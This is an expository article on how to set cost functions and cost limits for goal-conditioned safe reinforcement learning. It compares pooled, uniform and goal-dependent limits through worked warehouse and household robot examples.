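# Specifying safety constraints across many goals in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

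## Goals, costs and limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to pursue many goals, such as driving to whichever spot an operator names. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and limits how much of it may accumulate. Designers usually choose the cost and the limit for one task. When an agent accepts many goals, each goal is in effect a separate task, and somebody has to decide what counts as unsafe, and how much of it is tolerable, for all of them.

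### States, actions and return

For a small wheeled robot on a warehouse floor, the state s is whatever matters about the present moment, such as the robot's position and speed and the obstacles around it. Its action a is a motor command. The next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to every step. These parts and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 make up a Markov decision process. The robot's policy π is its rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

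The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.98, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.82 at the start if it arrives after 10 steps and about 0.36 if it arrives after 50, so the robot gets a higher return by earning the reward sooner. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). Many algorithms do this by learning a value function V(s), the expected return from state s onwards, or the related function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. A neural network that has learned Q is called a critic because the algorithm uses it to grade the policy's actions.

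### One policy for many goals

A reward for reaching bay 4 doesn't train the robot to reach bay 7. Training a separate policy for each bay would work, but each policy would have to relearn most of the same things, such as how the robot turns and where the walls are. The alternative is to make the goal g an input to both the policy, π(a | s, g), and the reward, r(s, a, g). The same network then drives the robot to bay 4 or bay 7, depending on which goal it receives.

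*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) made the goal an input to the value function. A single function V(s, g; θ), with adjustable parameters θ, predicts the return from state s when the goal is g. Its values can be laid out in a table with a row for every state and a column for every goal. Experience fills in only some of the cells, and the function has to estimate the rest. Schaul and colleagues factorised the table into a short vector for each state and another for each goal, then trained two networks to produce those vectors.

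The experiments used small grid worlds. On a 7-by-7 grid with deadly lava blocks, training on a random half of the possible goals produced useful behaviour on the other half. In a maze of four rooms, an agent trained on goals in three of them could reach goals in the fourth. This generalisation is more modest than it sounds, because the method described goals and states by the same features and had already encountered the fourth room's squares as states. The lava mattered only through the reward that a dead agent missed, and the set-up had no separate measure of danger.

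Goal rewards tend to be sparse. A common choice gives the robot −1 at every step until it is within some tolerance of the goal, and 0 once it is there. An untrained robot almost never reaches bay 7, so its records contain only rewards of −1 and it has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with hindsight relabelling, which is now a standard tool. Suppose the robot sets out for bay 7 and ends up beside the loading door. The trip failed as an attempt at bay 7 but would have succeeded as an attempt at the loading door. The algorithm therefore stores every step of the trip with the original goal, stores it again with a goal that the robot did reach, and recomputes the reward for the substitute goal.

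The trick is valid because the goal influences the robot's actions but not the physics. Whatever the robot was trying to do, its motor command in that state led to the next state. The trick requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, and a reward formula that works for any goal.

In a toy problem where the agent must flip bits to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm could handle strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. In simulation, a robot arm that had to push, slide or lift objects to random target positions learned none of the three tasks without relabelling, but performed all three almost perfectly with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by giving each recorded step four or eight substitute goals that the agent reached later in the same episode.

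### Costs and a limit on them

Nothing so far keeps the warehouse robot off the walkway where people pass. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every step on the walkway. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued against this because a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty yields which level of safety. The robot learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. They proposed specifying safety separately from task performance, with the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the standard framework.

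The basic reference for the CMDP is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It adds to the ordinary process a cost function c(s, a), which charges a number for each unsafe state or action, and a cost limit d. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, the problem with one cost is:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

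J_C(π) is the expected accumulated cost, defined the same way as the expected return but with c in place of r. It can also be computed by multiplying the cost of each state and action, which the cost function fixes, by how often the policy visits them, with later visits discounted, and adding up the results. A process may have several cost functions, each with its own limit. The formulation assumes that at least one policy meets every limit.

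Suppose the robot can reach bay 7 by a short route of 20 steps, 5 of them on the walkway, or by a long route of 40 steps that avoids the walkway. Each step earns −1, each step on the walkway incurs a cost of 1, the limit is d = 2, and there is no discounting. The short route breaks the limit and the long route satisfies it. The best policy under the constraint mixes the two, taking the short route on 40% of trips, for an average cost of exactly 2 and an average return of −32. This fits Altman's general result, reported by Kushwaha and colleagues, that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy which does not change over time but which may have to randomise. The mixed policy is allowed because the limit applies to *expected* cost, though whoever set it at 2 may not have intended to allow trips with a cost of 5.

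Algorithms mostly reach such solutions through the Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a price:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. In the example the short route then scores −20 − 5λ and the long route −40, so they tie at λ = 4. This looks like the penalty that Ray and colleagues objected to, except that the algorithm finds the penalty instead of the designer. After each round of training it makes the update

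λ ← λ + α(J_C(π) − d)

with a small step size α, and never lets λ fall below zero. Starting from λ = 0 the robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 3, so λ climbs. Once λ passes 4 the robot switches to the long route, comes in under the limit by 2, and λ drifts down again. Rises in proportion to 3 have to balance falls in proportion to 2, and the robot therefore spends two-fifths of its rounds on the short route, which is the 40% from before. (At any one moment, though, its policy is simply one route or the other.) Theory guarantees that the best multiplier solves the original problem only under certain conditions, which finite CMDPs meet and neural networks generally do not.

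To penalize cost step by step, an algorithm needs to know which actions lead to it. It learns this with a cost critic, a function Q_C(s, a) that predicts the discounted total cost from taking action a in state s onward. The algorithm trains the cost critic as it trains the reward critic, using as the target the current step's cost plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next step. At the edge of the walkway, Q_C is high for driving ahead and low for turning away. Each prediction applies to a particular policy, because the future cost depends on where the robot goes afterwards.

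Accumulated cost is one way to express a safety requirement. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. For example, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 on every trip has the same expected cost as one that incurs a cost of 100 on one trip in a hundred. A state-wise constraint is stricter. It requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step, so low cost at one step cannot offset high cost at another. Engineers often enforce it from outside the policy with a safety filter, a component that replaces a proposed action when it predicts that the action would make a violation unavoidable. A probability constraint caps the chance that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*,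 connect this constraint to accumulated cost by showing that the probability of at least one unsafe visit is never greater than the expected number of unsafe visits. A limit of 0.05 on the expected number therefore keeps the probability at or below 5%, but a limit of 1 or more does not constrain the probability.

### How benchmarks set the cost and the limit

The limits in common use are well above 1. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that did much to set the field's conventions. In its Goal task, a robot drives to a marked spot on a plane scattered with hazards. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) uses two versions of the task and describes how it works. The hazards are placed at random at the start of each episode, often between the robot and the goal, and the robot senses the hazards and the goal through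 a coarse imitation of lidar. The robot is rewarded for progress towards the goal and receives a large bonus for reaching it. The goal then moves to a new random place. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor suite, keeps this rule.

The task is therefore goal-conditioned in effect, though it is seldom called that. The policy receives the goal's position through the sensors, and one policy has to serve every position. The definition of safety, however, does not depend on the goal. A hazard has the same cost whether the robot is driving past it or has its goal right behind it.

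The cost limit also stays the same across goals. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark modelled on Safety-Gymnasium, defines a policy as safe when its cost over an episode stays below d = 25. *Safe CoR* (2024) varies the limit by type of task, using 0.025 for driving to a goal and 0.02 for pressing a button. If these are limits per step, the first equals 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Within the Goal task, every goal position has the same limit. Ray and colleagues class the limit as a human-selected setting.

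The cost limit of 25 applies to all the goals in an episode together, and individual goals have no limits of their own. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode in which an algorithm that ignores cost reaches 33 goals by going straight through the hazards, while an algorithm that accounts for cost reaches 31 by steering around most of them. The formal definition in *CRAX* is stricter than the test used in the experiments. It requires the expected cost to stay within d from every possible starting state, whereas the experiments compare the average cost over 128 test episodes with 25, so a policy could pass the test without meeting the definition.

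### A constrained process with goals

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, put the two formalisms together explicitly. They work offline, which means that the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trips and cannot go out to collect more, and they add a recovery policy that takes over when the predicted cost is too high. Their constrained goal-augmented Markov decision process has states, actions, goals, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a cost. They write the limit as l rather than d. The goal enters some of these parts and not others:

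| Part | Form | Does it depend on the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | P(s′ \| s, a) | No |
| Reward | r(s, a, g) = 1 if the state is close enough to g, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Policy | π(a \| s, g) | Yes |
| Cost function | c(s, a) | No |
| Cost limit | l | No |
| Lagrange multiplier | λ | No |
| Cost critic | Q_C(s, a, g) | Yes, through the policy |

In the last row, the cost of a step on the walkway is the same for every goal, but the future cost is not, because a robot bound for bay 7 will go on to cross the walkway and a robot bound for bay 4 may turn off before it. The critic therefore needs the goal as an input even though the cost function does not. When hindsight relabelling swaps one goal for another, the algorithm has to recompute the reward but can keep the recorded cost of each step.

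The agent is to solve

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ] over goals g drawn from p(g), subject to J_C(π) ≤ l

where the expectation in the objective runs over goals as well as actions. Cao and colleagues define J_C as the expected discounted cost when the actions come from π(· | sₜ, g), and they leave open what happens to g. The constraint could apply to the average over all goals, or to each goal separately. Their single multiplier fits the average more naturally, and so does the offline version of the constraint, which takes its expectation over the recorded data as a whole. The two readings permit quite different behaviour.

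In the experiments, a simulated arm reaches, pushes, slides or lifts towards random target positions near a randomly placed obstacle. The state includes the obstacle's position, so a cost function that doesn't depend on the goal can still penalise the right region of space. A step has a cost of 1 when the gripper or the object is inside a box around the obstacle. (The printed formula reverses this, evidently by mistake.) The limit is 1.5 in all four tasks, which Cao and colleagues explain as an average of 1.5 violations per episode. This limit is the same whether the target is on the open table or just behind the obstacle.

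One argument for defining safety independently of the goal is that constraints may carry over from task to task better than rewards do, as Ray and colleagues conjectured. They gave the example of a rule against striking a human, which holds whatever the robot is building. Their conjecture concerns the cost function and does not by itself settle how large the limit should be. It also leaves open whether one cost function and one limit, fixed before any goal is named, still express what the designer meant by "safe" for every goal the policy may later receive.

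## Formal analysis of a single cost limit

Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, claim that the cost function and cost limit of constrained reinforcement learning do not apply to a goal-conditioned agent, because both depend on the task and each goal is in effect a separate task. They give no argument for this, yet their experiments use a single cost function for every goal, based on how close the robot is to an obstacle. They treat the limit as a hyper-parameter, tuned for good results, which penalises unsafe actions without requiring strict compliance. They set it to 10 throughout. In their tests of navigation by camera, a policy trained without any constraint averaged a cost of about 1 to 3 on the easy problems and 13 to 16 on the hard ones, so the limit was far higher than the easy problems needed and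 lower than the cost the hard ones tended to incur.

The claim covers both the cost function and the limit. For now, we assume that the cost function is right for every goal and ask whether a single number can serve as the limit for all of them.

### Three readings of one limit

Write J_C(π, g) for the expected accumulated cost of policy π when its goal is g. There are three ways to limit it:

- Pooled limit: E_g[ J_C(π, g) ] ≤ d, where the average runs over goals drawn from p(g).
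- Uniform per-goal limit: J_C(π, g) ≤ d for every goal g.
- Goal-dependent limit: J_C(π, g) ≤ d(g) for every goal g.

A policy that meets the uniform limit also meets the pooled limit, but the reverse does not always hold. One can also think of the pooled limit as a goal-dependent limit whose values the optimiser sets, as long as they average at most d.

The pooled reading is the default. In the standard formulation, as Wachi and colleagues describe it, the constraint limits the expected cost averaged over a distribution of starting states. A goal-conditioned problem becomes an ordinary CMDP if the goal is treated as part of the state, drawn at random at the start of the episode and fixed until the end. The average over starting states is then also an average over goals. An engineer who trains a goal-conditioned policy with an off-the-shelf CMDP algorithm therefore gets a pooled limit, perhaps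 without having thought about it.

### Two goals under a limit of 10

The numbers in this illustration are invented. An operator sends the warehouse robot to a near goal and a far goal equally often, and the cost limit is d = 10. The robot can reach each goal by a shortcut through a busy area or by a detour that avoids some or all of it. There is no discounting, and the robot should take as few steps as possible.

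| Goal | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 5 steps, cost 4 | 9 steps, cost 0 |
| Far | 20 steps, cost 18 | 32 steps, cost 12 |

If the robot always takes the shortcut, its average cost is (4 + 18)/2 = 11, slightly above the pooled limit of 10. To meet the limit, it has to reduce the sum of the two costs by 2. On the way to the near goal, the detour adds 4 steps and removes 4 units of cost, or one step per unit. On the way to the far goal, it adds 12 steps and removes 6 units, or two steps per unit. Since reducing cost takes fewer extra steps on the near trip, the best policy takes the near detour half the time and the far shortcut every time. The costs are then 2 and 18, which average 10. The constraint has made the robot more careful only on the near trip, which was already fairly safe, even though the far trip causes most of the cost.

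The uniform limit of 10 makes the far goal infeasible, because no policy can reach it at a cost below 12. It also has no effect on the near goal, where the cost never exceeds 4. No other uniform limit fixes both problems, since it would have to be at least 12 to make the far goal feasible and below 4 to affect the near goal.

Separate limits of 1 for the near goal and 13 for the far goal constrain both trips. The robot may then take the near shortcut on a quarter of its trips and the far shortcut on a sixth.

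| Limit | Near goal | Far goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 10 | Cost 2, 7 steps | Cost 18, 20 steps | 13.5 |
| Uniform, 10 | Cost 4, 5 steps | Infeasible | None |
| Goal-dependent, 1 and 13 | Cost 1, 8 steps | Cost 13, 30 steps | 19 |

### Why a shared multiplier gives this result

The pooled result follows from the Lagrangian. With goals included, it reads

L(π, λ) = E_g[ J(π, g) − λ J_C(π, g) ] + λd

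The last term does not depend on the policy. Since the policy takes the goal as an input, a sufficiently flexible policy can act differently for each goal, and the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each goal: maximise J(π, g) − λ J_C(π, g). All these problems share the same λ, which is the number of extra steps the robot should accept to avoid one unit of cost.

For the near goal the shortcut scores −5 − 4λ and the detour −9, so they tie at λ = 1. For the far goal the shortcut scores −20 − 18λ and the detour −32 − 12λ, so they tie at λ = 2. As λ rises from zero, the average cost falls in two jumps:

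- For λ below 1 the robot takes both shortcuts, at an average cost of 11.
- For λ between 1 and 2 it takes the near detour and the far shortcut, at an average cost of 9.
- For λ above 2 it takes both detours, at an average cost of 6.

A limit of 10 lies between 9 and 11, so the multiplier settles at 1, where the routes to the near goal are equally good and the robot can mix them. The far trip changes only once the pooled limit drops below 9, and by then the robot no longer takes the near shortcut at all. Below 6, no policy that reaches both goals meets the limit.

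A single pooled limit applies the same penalty per unit of cost to every goal, which gives the fewest steps for a given total cost. Separate limits of 1 and 13 produce an average cost of 7 and an average trip of 19 steps, while a pooled limit of 7 gives the same average cost with 18.5 steps. If the cost represents battery wear or money, it doesn't matter which trip incurs it, and the pooled limit saves half a step per trip on average. If it represents danger to people who work along the far route, the robot's caution on other routes does not protect them.

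Separate limits need separate multipliers. The Lagrangian becomes

L(π, λ) = E_g[ J(π, g) − λ(g)(J_C(π, g) − d(g)) ]

and each goal's multiplier now rises or falls with that goal's own excess, J_C(π, g) − d(g).

With limits of 1 for the near goal and 13 for the far goal, the multipliers settle at 1 and 2 respectively. No shared value can replace them. With λ = 1, the robot still takes the far shortcut, at a cost of 18. With λ = 2, it can meet both limits, but it always takes the near detour, which takes 9 steps when the limit would have allowed 8. When goals vary continuously, the algorithm must also learn λ(g) as a function that generalises to new goals, as the policy does.

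The far goal is infeasible under the uniform limit of 10. Its cost exceeds the limit by at least 2 in every round, so the same update increases its multiplier without bound.

### What a pooled limit still guarantees

A pooled limit is not empty. Costs are non-negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

P_g( J_C(π, g) ≥ t ) ≤ d/t for any t > 0

With d = 10, goals with an expected cost of 50 or more can make up at most a fifth of the draws, because a larger share would push the average above 10 even if every other goal had zero cost.

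For a single goal that comes up with probability p(g), the same reasoning gives J_C(π, g) ≤ d/p(g), so the bound is weaker for rarer goals. The far goal comes up half the time, so its expected cost cannot exceed 20. A goal that comes up once in a thousand trips could have an expected cost of 10,000. If goals vary continuously, each goal has probability zero, and the pooled limit does not bound its expected cost.

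It also depends on the mix of goals. If the operator starts sending the robot to the far goal on three trips out of four, the policy from the example still incurs 2 on each near trip and 18 on each far trip, so its average rises from 10 to 14. Retraining on the new mix restores the average of 10, but the robot then takes the far shortcut on only 22% of far trips instead of all of them. If the far goal falls instead to one trip in four, the robot can take both shortcuts every time and average 7.5, so the limit no longer restricts it. If the far goal rises above five trips in six, no policy that reaches both goals can meet the limit. The risk the robot may take on the way to the far goal thus depends on how often the operator sends it to the near one, which is hard to defend as a safety rule.

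Training can also change the mix of goals. Algorithms often select practice goals to speed up learning, and Feng and colleagues select theirs by predicted distance or cost. The multiplier then enforces the cost limit on average over the practice goals, which may be quite unlike the goals users request after training.

Wachi and colleagues also describe a stricter constraint, under which the accumulated cost of a trip must stay within the limit with probability 1. This removes the averaging over repeated trips to one goal and over different goals. Under limits of 1 and 13 for every trip, the robot could no longer mix routes and would have to take both detours. The size of the limit is still a problem, because a limit of 10 on every trip rules out the far goal and leaves the near one unconstrained.

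### How discounting changes the limit

The example left out the standard constraint's discounting, which makes the constraint treat near and far goals differently. With γ = 0.99, a cost incurred at step 200 is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Suppose the robot hits a shelf as it arrives, at a cost of 20. The collision adds about 19 to the discounted cost if the goal is 5 steps away, which breaks a limit of 10, but only about 2.7 if the goal is 200 steps away, which is well within the limit.

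Wachi and colleagues give a formula that makes this easier to see. They track the remaining budget η, the amount of cost that a trip may still incur. It starts at the limit and changes at every step by

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Dividing by γ makes the unspent budget grow. A robot that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs no cost for 200 steps ends with about 75.

A uniform limit on discounted cost therefore already depends on the goal, because it permits more undiscounted cost when the danger comes later. The size of this allowance for distant goals depends on γ, which engineers usually choose to suit the reward. Wachi and colleagues' formulation gives the cost its own discount factor. When episodes have a fixed length, an engineer can set this factor to 1, which removes the effect, but the cost critic then has to predict further ahead without the help of discounting.

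### Moving the limit into the cost function

There is a simple way to rewrite a goal-dependent limit as a goal-dependent cost. Define

c̃(s, a, g) = c(s, a) − (1 − γ)d(g)

Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of the subtracted amounts over infinitely many steps is d(g). The expected discounted sum of c̃ is therefore J_C(π, g) − d(g), and the constraint J_C(π, g) ≤ d(g) holds exactly when this sum is at most zero. With γ = 0.99 and d(g) = 13, the amount subtracted from the robot's cost at each step is 0.13.

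The two halves of Feng and colleagues' claim are thus less separate than they look. A limit that varies with the goal can become a single limit of zero if the cost function varies with the goal instead. The reverse isn't always possible. For a given goal, the credit is the same whatever the robot does, so it never changes which of two routes has the higher cost. A goal-dependent limit therefore can't replace a cost function that treats the same action as dangerous on the way to one goal and harmless on the way to another.

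If the episode ends when the robot arrives, the formula's credits end too, so a slower robot collects more of them. Subtracting all of d(g) at the first step avoids this. The new cost can also be negative, which rules out results that assume non-negative costs, such as Markov's inequality and Wachi and colleagues' proof that a trip stays within its limit exactly when every step stays within the remaining budget. Dividing the original cost by d(g) and using a limit of 1 keeps the costs non-negative, as long as every d(g) is above zero.

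The rewriting also doesn't remove the need for separate multipliers, because an algorithm that averages over goals doesn't enforce the limit d(g) for each one. Pooling c̃ over the two goals with limits of 1 and 13 requires only that the average cost be at most 7. As before, the robot would then always take the near detour and incur an expected cost of 14 on the far trip, which exceeds that trip's limit of 13.

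### Fixed tolerance, or a margin above the minimum

Defenders of a single limit can reply that it sets how much harm the owner will accept on a trip, which doesn't increase because the destination is further away. On this view, the robot should refuse to go if it cannot reach the far goal at a cost of 10 or less. They can also reply that the limit isn't flawed for leaving the near trip unchanged, since that trip's cost of 4 is already within the limit.

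This reply is strong where the cost stands for injury. However, it supports the uniform reading and not the pooled one, which sends the robot to the far goal at a cost of 18. It also assumes that the robot can refuse a goal, which the standard formulation does not provide for. If episodes last 100 steps and the robot can stay where it is at no cost, a limit of 10 on the far goal becomes technically satisfiable. The policy with the fewest expected steps then takes the detour on five trips out of six and stays at home on the sixth, for an expected cost of exactly 10. An owner who meant 10 as the most harm acceptable on a trip would not want this. To refuse properly, the system needs to compare the limit with C_min(g), the lowest expected cost at which any policy reaches g, before the robot sets off.

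The owner's tolerance might also apply to each hour of operation instead of each trip. In the example, the shortcuts cost 0.8 and 0.9 per step and the detours 0 and 0.375, so a uniform limit of 0.5 per step would constrain both trips and leave both feasible. But a robot can lower its cost per step by waiting. If it takes the far shortcut and waits 16 steps in a safe corner, its cost of 18 is spread over 36 steps and it meets the limit, although the people on the route have faced the same danger.

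Another option is to define the limit relative to the minimum:

d(g) = C_min(g) + m

With a margin of m = 1, this gives the limits of 1 and 13 from the example. Every goal that the robot can reach is now feasible, and the limit affects every goal whose fastest route exceeds the cost of its safest route by more than m. The rule controls only avoidable cost, the part that the robot incurs to save time. The objection is that it therefore allows the most risk for the riskiest goals and excludes none of them. If the safest route to a goal costs 500, the limit is 501.

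The designer can add a ceiling D on the total, so that the robot refuses any goal with C_min(g) above D and otherwise uses the smaller of D and C_min(g) + m as its limit. The designer then chooses two numbers, neither of which depends on the goal. D is the most harm tolerable on a trip, and m is the most avoidable harm that a faster trip may involve. A single limit uses one number for both purposes, which is why 10 was too low for the far goal and too high for the near one.

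The difficulty is finding C_min(g). An algorithm could train a second policy to reach each goal at the lowest possible cost and use that policy's cost critic to estimate C_min(g). For a new goal, the estimate can be wrong. If it is too low by more than m, the goal becomes infeasible again, and if it is too high, the robot may incur more avoidable cost than the designer intended.

### A limit of zero

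A cost limit of zero needs no adjustment from goal to goal. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero where any cost means a catastrophic failure, because no amount of it is acceptable. In their view, using a positive limit confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. As evidence, they cite the levels of violation that agents needed to make progress in learning: around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a pushing task, and well below 1 on tasks about speed limits or driving in a circle. These levels differ between tasks rather than between goals within one task, but they support Feng and colleagues' remark that a workable positive limit depends on the task.

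Most of the problems above disappear when the cost limit is zero. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if practically all of them are zero, so a pooled limit of zero also sets a limit of zero on each trip and on each goal that has a positive chance of coming up. Changing the proportions of those goals makes no difference, and neither does discounting, since a positive cost stays positive however late it comes.

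The remaining issue is feasibility, since the far goal in the example has a minimum cost of 12 and is out of reach. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost function penalizes. Feng and colleagues' function assigns a cost of up to 2 at the edge of an obstacle, falling steadily to zero at a set distance from it. Under a limit of zero, every goal within that distance would be infeasible, even if the robot could stop there without touching anything. A limit of zero therefore makes sense only if the cost function penalizes nothing except what must never happen. The designer doesn't have to tune the limit, but instead has to tune the cost function to separate what must never happen from what is acceptable.

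A limit of zero also causes trouble for the usual algorithms. The multiplier rises by α(J_C(π) − 0), which is never negative, so it can never fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value, with unsafe behaviour if it is small and lasting over-caution if it is large. Their method uses no multiplier. It restricts each update to a small change in the policy and calculates the largest cost reduction such a change could achieve. It then requires the update to achieve a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. For finite problems, they prove that an idealised version converges to the highest reward among policies with the lowest achievable cost, even when that cost is above zero.

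Wagner and colleagues tested the method on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The share of episodes without any violation was lowest on the two Goal tasks, at 68% and 66%, and reached as high as 100% on the others. Some rival algorithms were safer on the Goal tasks, at up to 89%, but earned negative rewards. The researchers attribute part of the remaining safety gap to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use. When they gave the rival algorithms a limit of 15 instead of zero, agents on the easier tasks became much less safe for little extra reward, while on the harder tasks rewards rose modestly and safety clearly fell. The evidence supports a limit of zero as a clear statement of what the designer wants, but doesn't show that current training methods can meet that limit on tasks with many goal positions.

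### Minimising cost instead of limiting it

The designer can also do without a limit on cost. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) makes reaching the goal a requirement and cost the quantity to minimise. The agent must reach the goal while staying out of an unsafe region, and should do so with the lowest accumulated cost. This adds a cost to the reach-avoid problem, the task of reaching one set of states without first entering another. The paper's objection to the CMDP is the one that the two-goal example illustrates. A threshold that is too small makes the problem infeasible and destabilises training, and with one that is too large the agent ignores the cost.

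They make the point with a small example of their own, which varies the starting state, whereas the one above varies the goal. The agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 for a reward of 10, or another at a cost of 20 for a reward of 20. From B it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 for a reward of 20, or give up for no cost and no reward. The lowest-cost policy that reaches a goal from both states has an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 15.

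No fixed weight on cost produces that policy. At A the agent picks the lower-cost goal only if the weight is at least 1, and at B it goes to the goal only if the weight is at most 2/3. A pooled threshold of 20 also fails, because the agent goes to the higher-cost goal from A and offsets the extra cost by giving up on a third of its trips from B, for an average reward of 16.67. (The paper prints 23.33, but its own numbers give 16.67, and the conclusion is the same.) Part of the difficulty is that the reward favours the higher-cost goal, and So and colleagues concede that a different reward would fix the example. However, choosing that reward requires knowing the best policy in advance. Separate thresholds of 10 for A and 30 for B also work, but setting them requires knowing the minimum cost from each state, which is the C_min problem again.

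Their algorithm, RC-PPO, finds those minimum costs as part of training. It learns a policy that takes a cost budget z as an input along with the state, and it subtracts each step's cost from z. A trip succeeds if the agent reaches the goal with z still at zero or above and has stayed out of the unsafe region. Once the policy is trained, a search finds the smallest z at each state for which the algorithm still predicts success. So and colleagues describe this as solving for the best threshold for every starting state. (Other methods also take the limit as an input, but leave the choice of its value to the user.)

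In simulated tasks that included a pendulum, two walking robots and a quadrotor in a wind field, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives, with accumulated costs up to 57% lower. It also outperformed a standard algorithm trained with each of 75 combinations of reward weights. The comparison with constrained algorithms is less convincing, because So and colleagues set the thresholds for those at a tenth, a third and the whole of RC-PPO's average cost, and the lower two may have been out of reach. In most of the tasks, the cost was control effort, a stand-in for energy, and avoiding the unsafe region was a separate, absolute constraint. The results are therefore better evidence about saving energy than about limiting harm. The theory assumes that each action has a single certain outcome, since otherwise no fixed budget exactly matches the cost of a trip.

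In the two-goal example, minimising cost means taking both detours, at costs of 0 and 12. This is the margin rule with m = 0, and it has the same weakness: the robot will go to a goal whose safest route costs 500 unless the unsafe region stops it. Minimising cost also ignores time, so the robot prefers a 500-step route with no cost to a 5-step route with a cost of 0.01. It also relies more on the cost function than a limit does. A small error in the cost function often makes no difference under a limit, because the route stays on the same side of it, but when the agent minimises cost, even a tiny error can change the route if two routes are nearly tied.

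## Formal analysis of a single cost function

Suppose now that the limit is settled but the cost function is not. The function c(s, a) assigns the same cost to an action in a given state regardless of the agent's goal. This is enough if and only if the designer wants each action in each state to have the same cost under every goal.

### Three rules for a household robot

An invented household robot has three rules to follow:

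- It must not break plates.
- It must not enter the bedroom unless its task is in there.
- It must stay below 0.2 metres per second within half a metre of its destination, because someone is usually waiting there and the robot has no sensor for people.

Breaking a plate is equally bad whether the agent is heading to the sink or the front door, so c(s, a) can penalize it without depending on the goal. Cao and colleagues motivate their work with a hazard of this type, a glass bottle between a robot and the place where it has to put an object.

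The bedroom is different because the robot should enter it to make the bed but not when carrying the post to the study. Let x be the cost of entering the bedroom and d the cost limit on every trip. The robot can make the bed only if x ≤ d, but when it carries the post, it will take a shortcut through the bedroom unless x > d. No values of x and d satisfy both conditions.

Separate limits of 1 for making the bed and 0 for delivering the post would solve this example, but these limits don't specify which room the robot may enter. Suppose that the nursery is also off limits, that entering any private room has a cost of 1, and that the robot may enter the bathroom to fetch a towel. A limit of 1 for that goal would also let it take a towel from the nursery. The designer could give each room its own cost function, which a CMDP allows, with a limit of 0 if entry is forbidden for the goal and no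 limit if it is allowed. These cost functions don't depend on the goal, but the designer still has to specify the permissions for each goal, now as limits.

The speed rule creates a slow zone that moves with the destination. Since c(s, a) doesn't depend on the destination, it can only require low speed everywhere or nowhere. If the robot can do 1 metre per second, a 10-metre trip takes 12 seconds with the slow zone and 50 seconds at low speed throughout. A sensor that added people's positions to the state would solve this problem, because the rule could then be "move slowly near people", which doesn't mention the goal. No sensor would solve the problem for the bedroom, because the permission to enter comes from the task itself.

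### Putting the goal into the state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) sets up a goal-conditioned CMDP and describes its constraints as specific to the task, but writes the constraint as C(s), a function of the state that leaves out the goal. *A tale of two goals* (2025) uses a more flexible notation for the states that end an episode, a set T(g) that depends on the goal. It adds that some states may end the episode whatever the goal is.

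Costs can have the same form. Once the goal counts as part of the state, as it did for the pooled limit, c(s, a, g) is an ordinary cost function on the larger state (s, g), and the expected cost, the multiplier and the cost critic keep their definitions. One such function covers all three rules:

c(s, a, g) = 1[a breaks a plate] + 1[a enters the bedroom and g is outside it] + 1[the robot is within 0.5 m of g and faster than 0.2 m/s]

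Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In practice, a designer would weight the three terms differently. The formalism lets the cost depend on the goal in any way, so Feng and colleagues' claim that cost functions do not apply to goal-conditioned agents is too strong.

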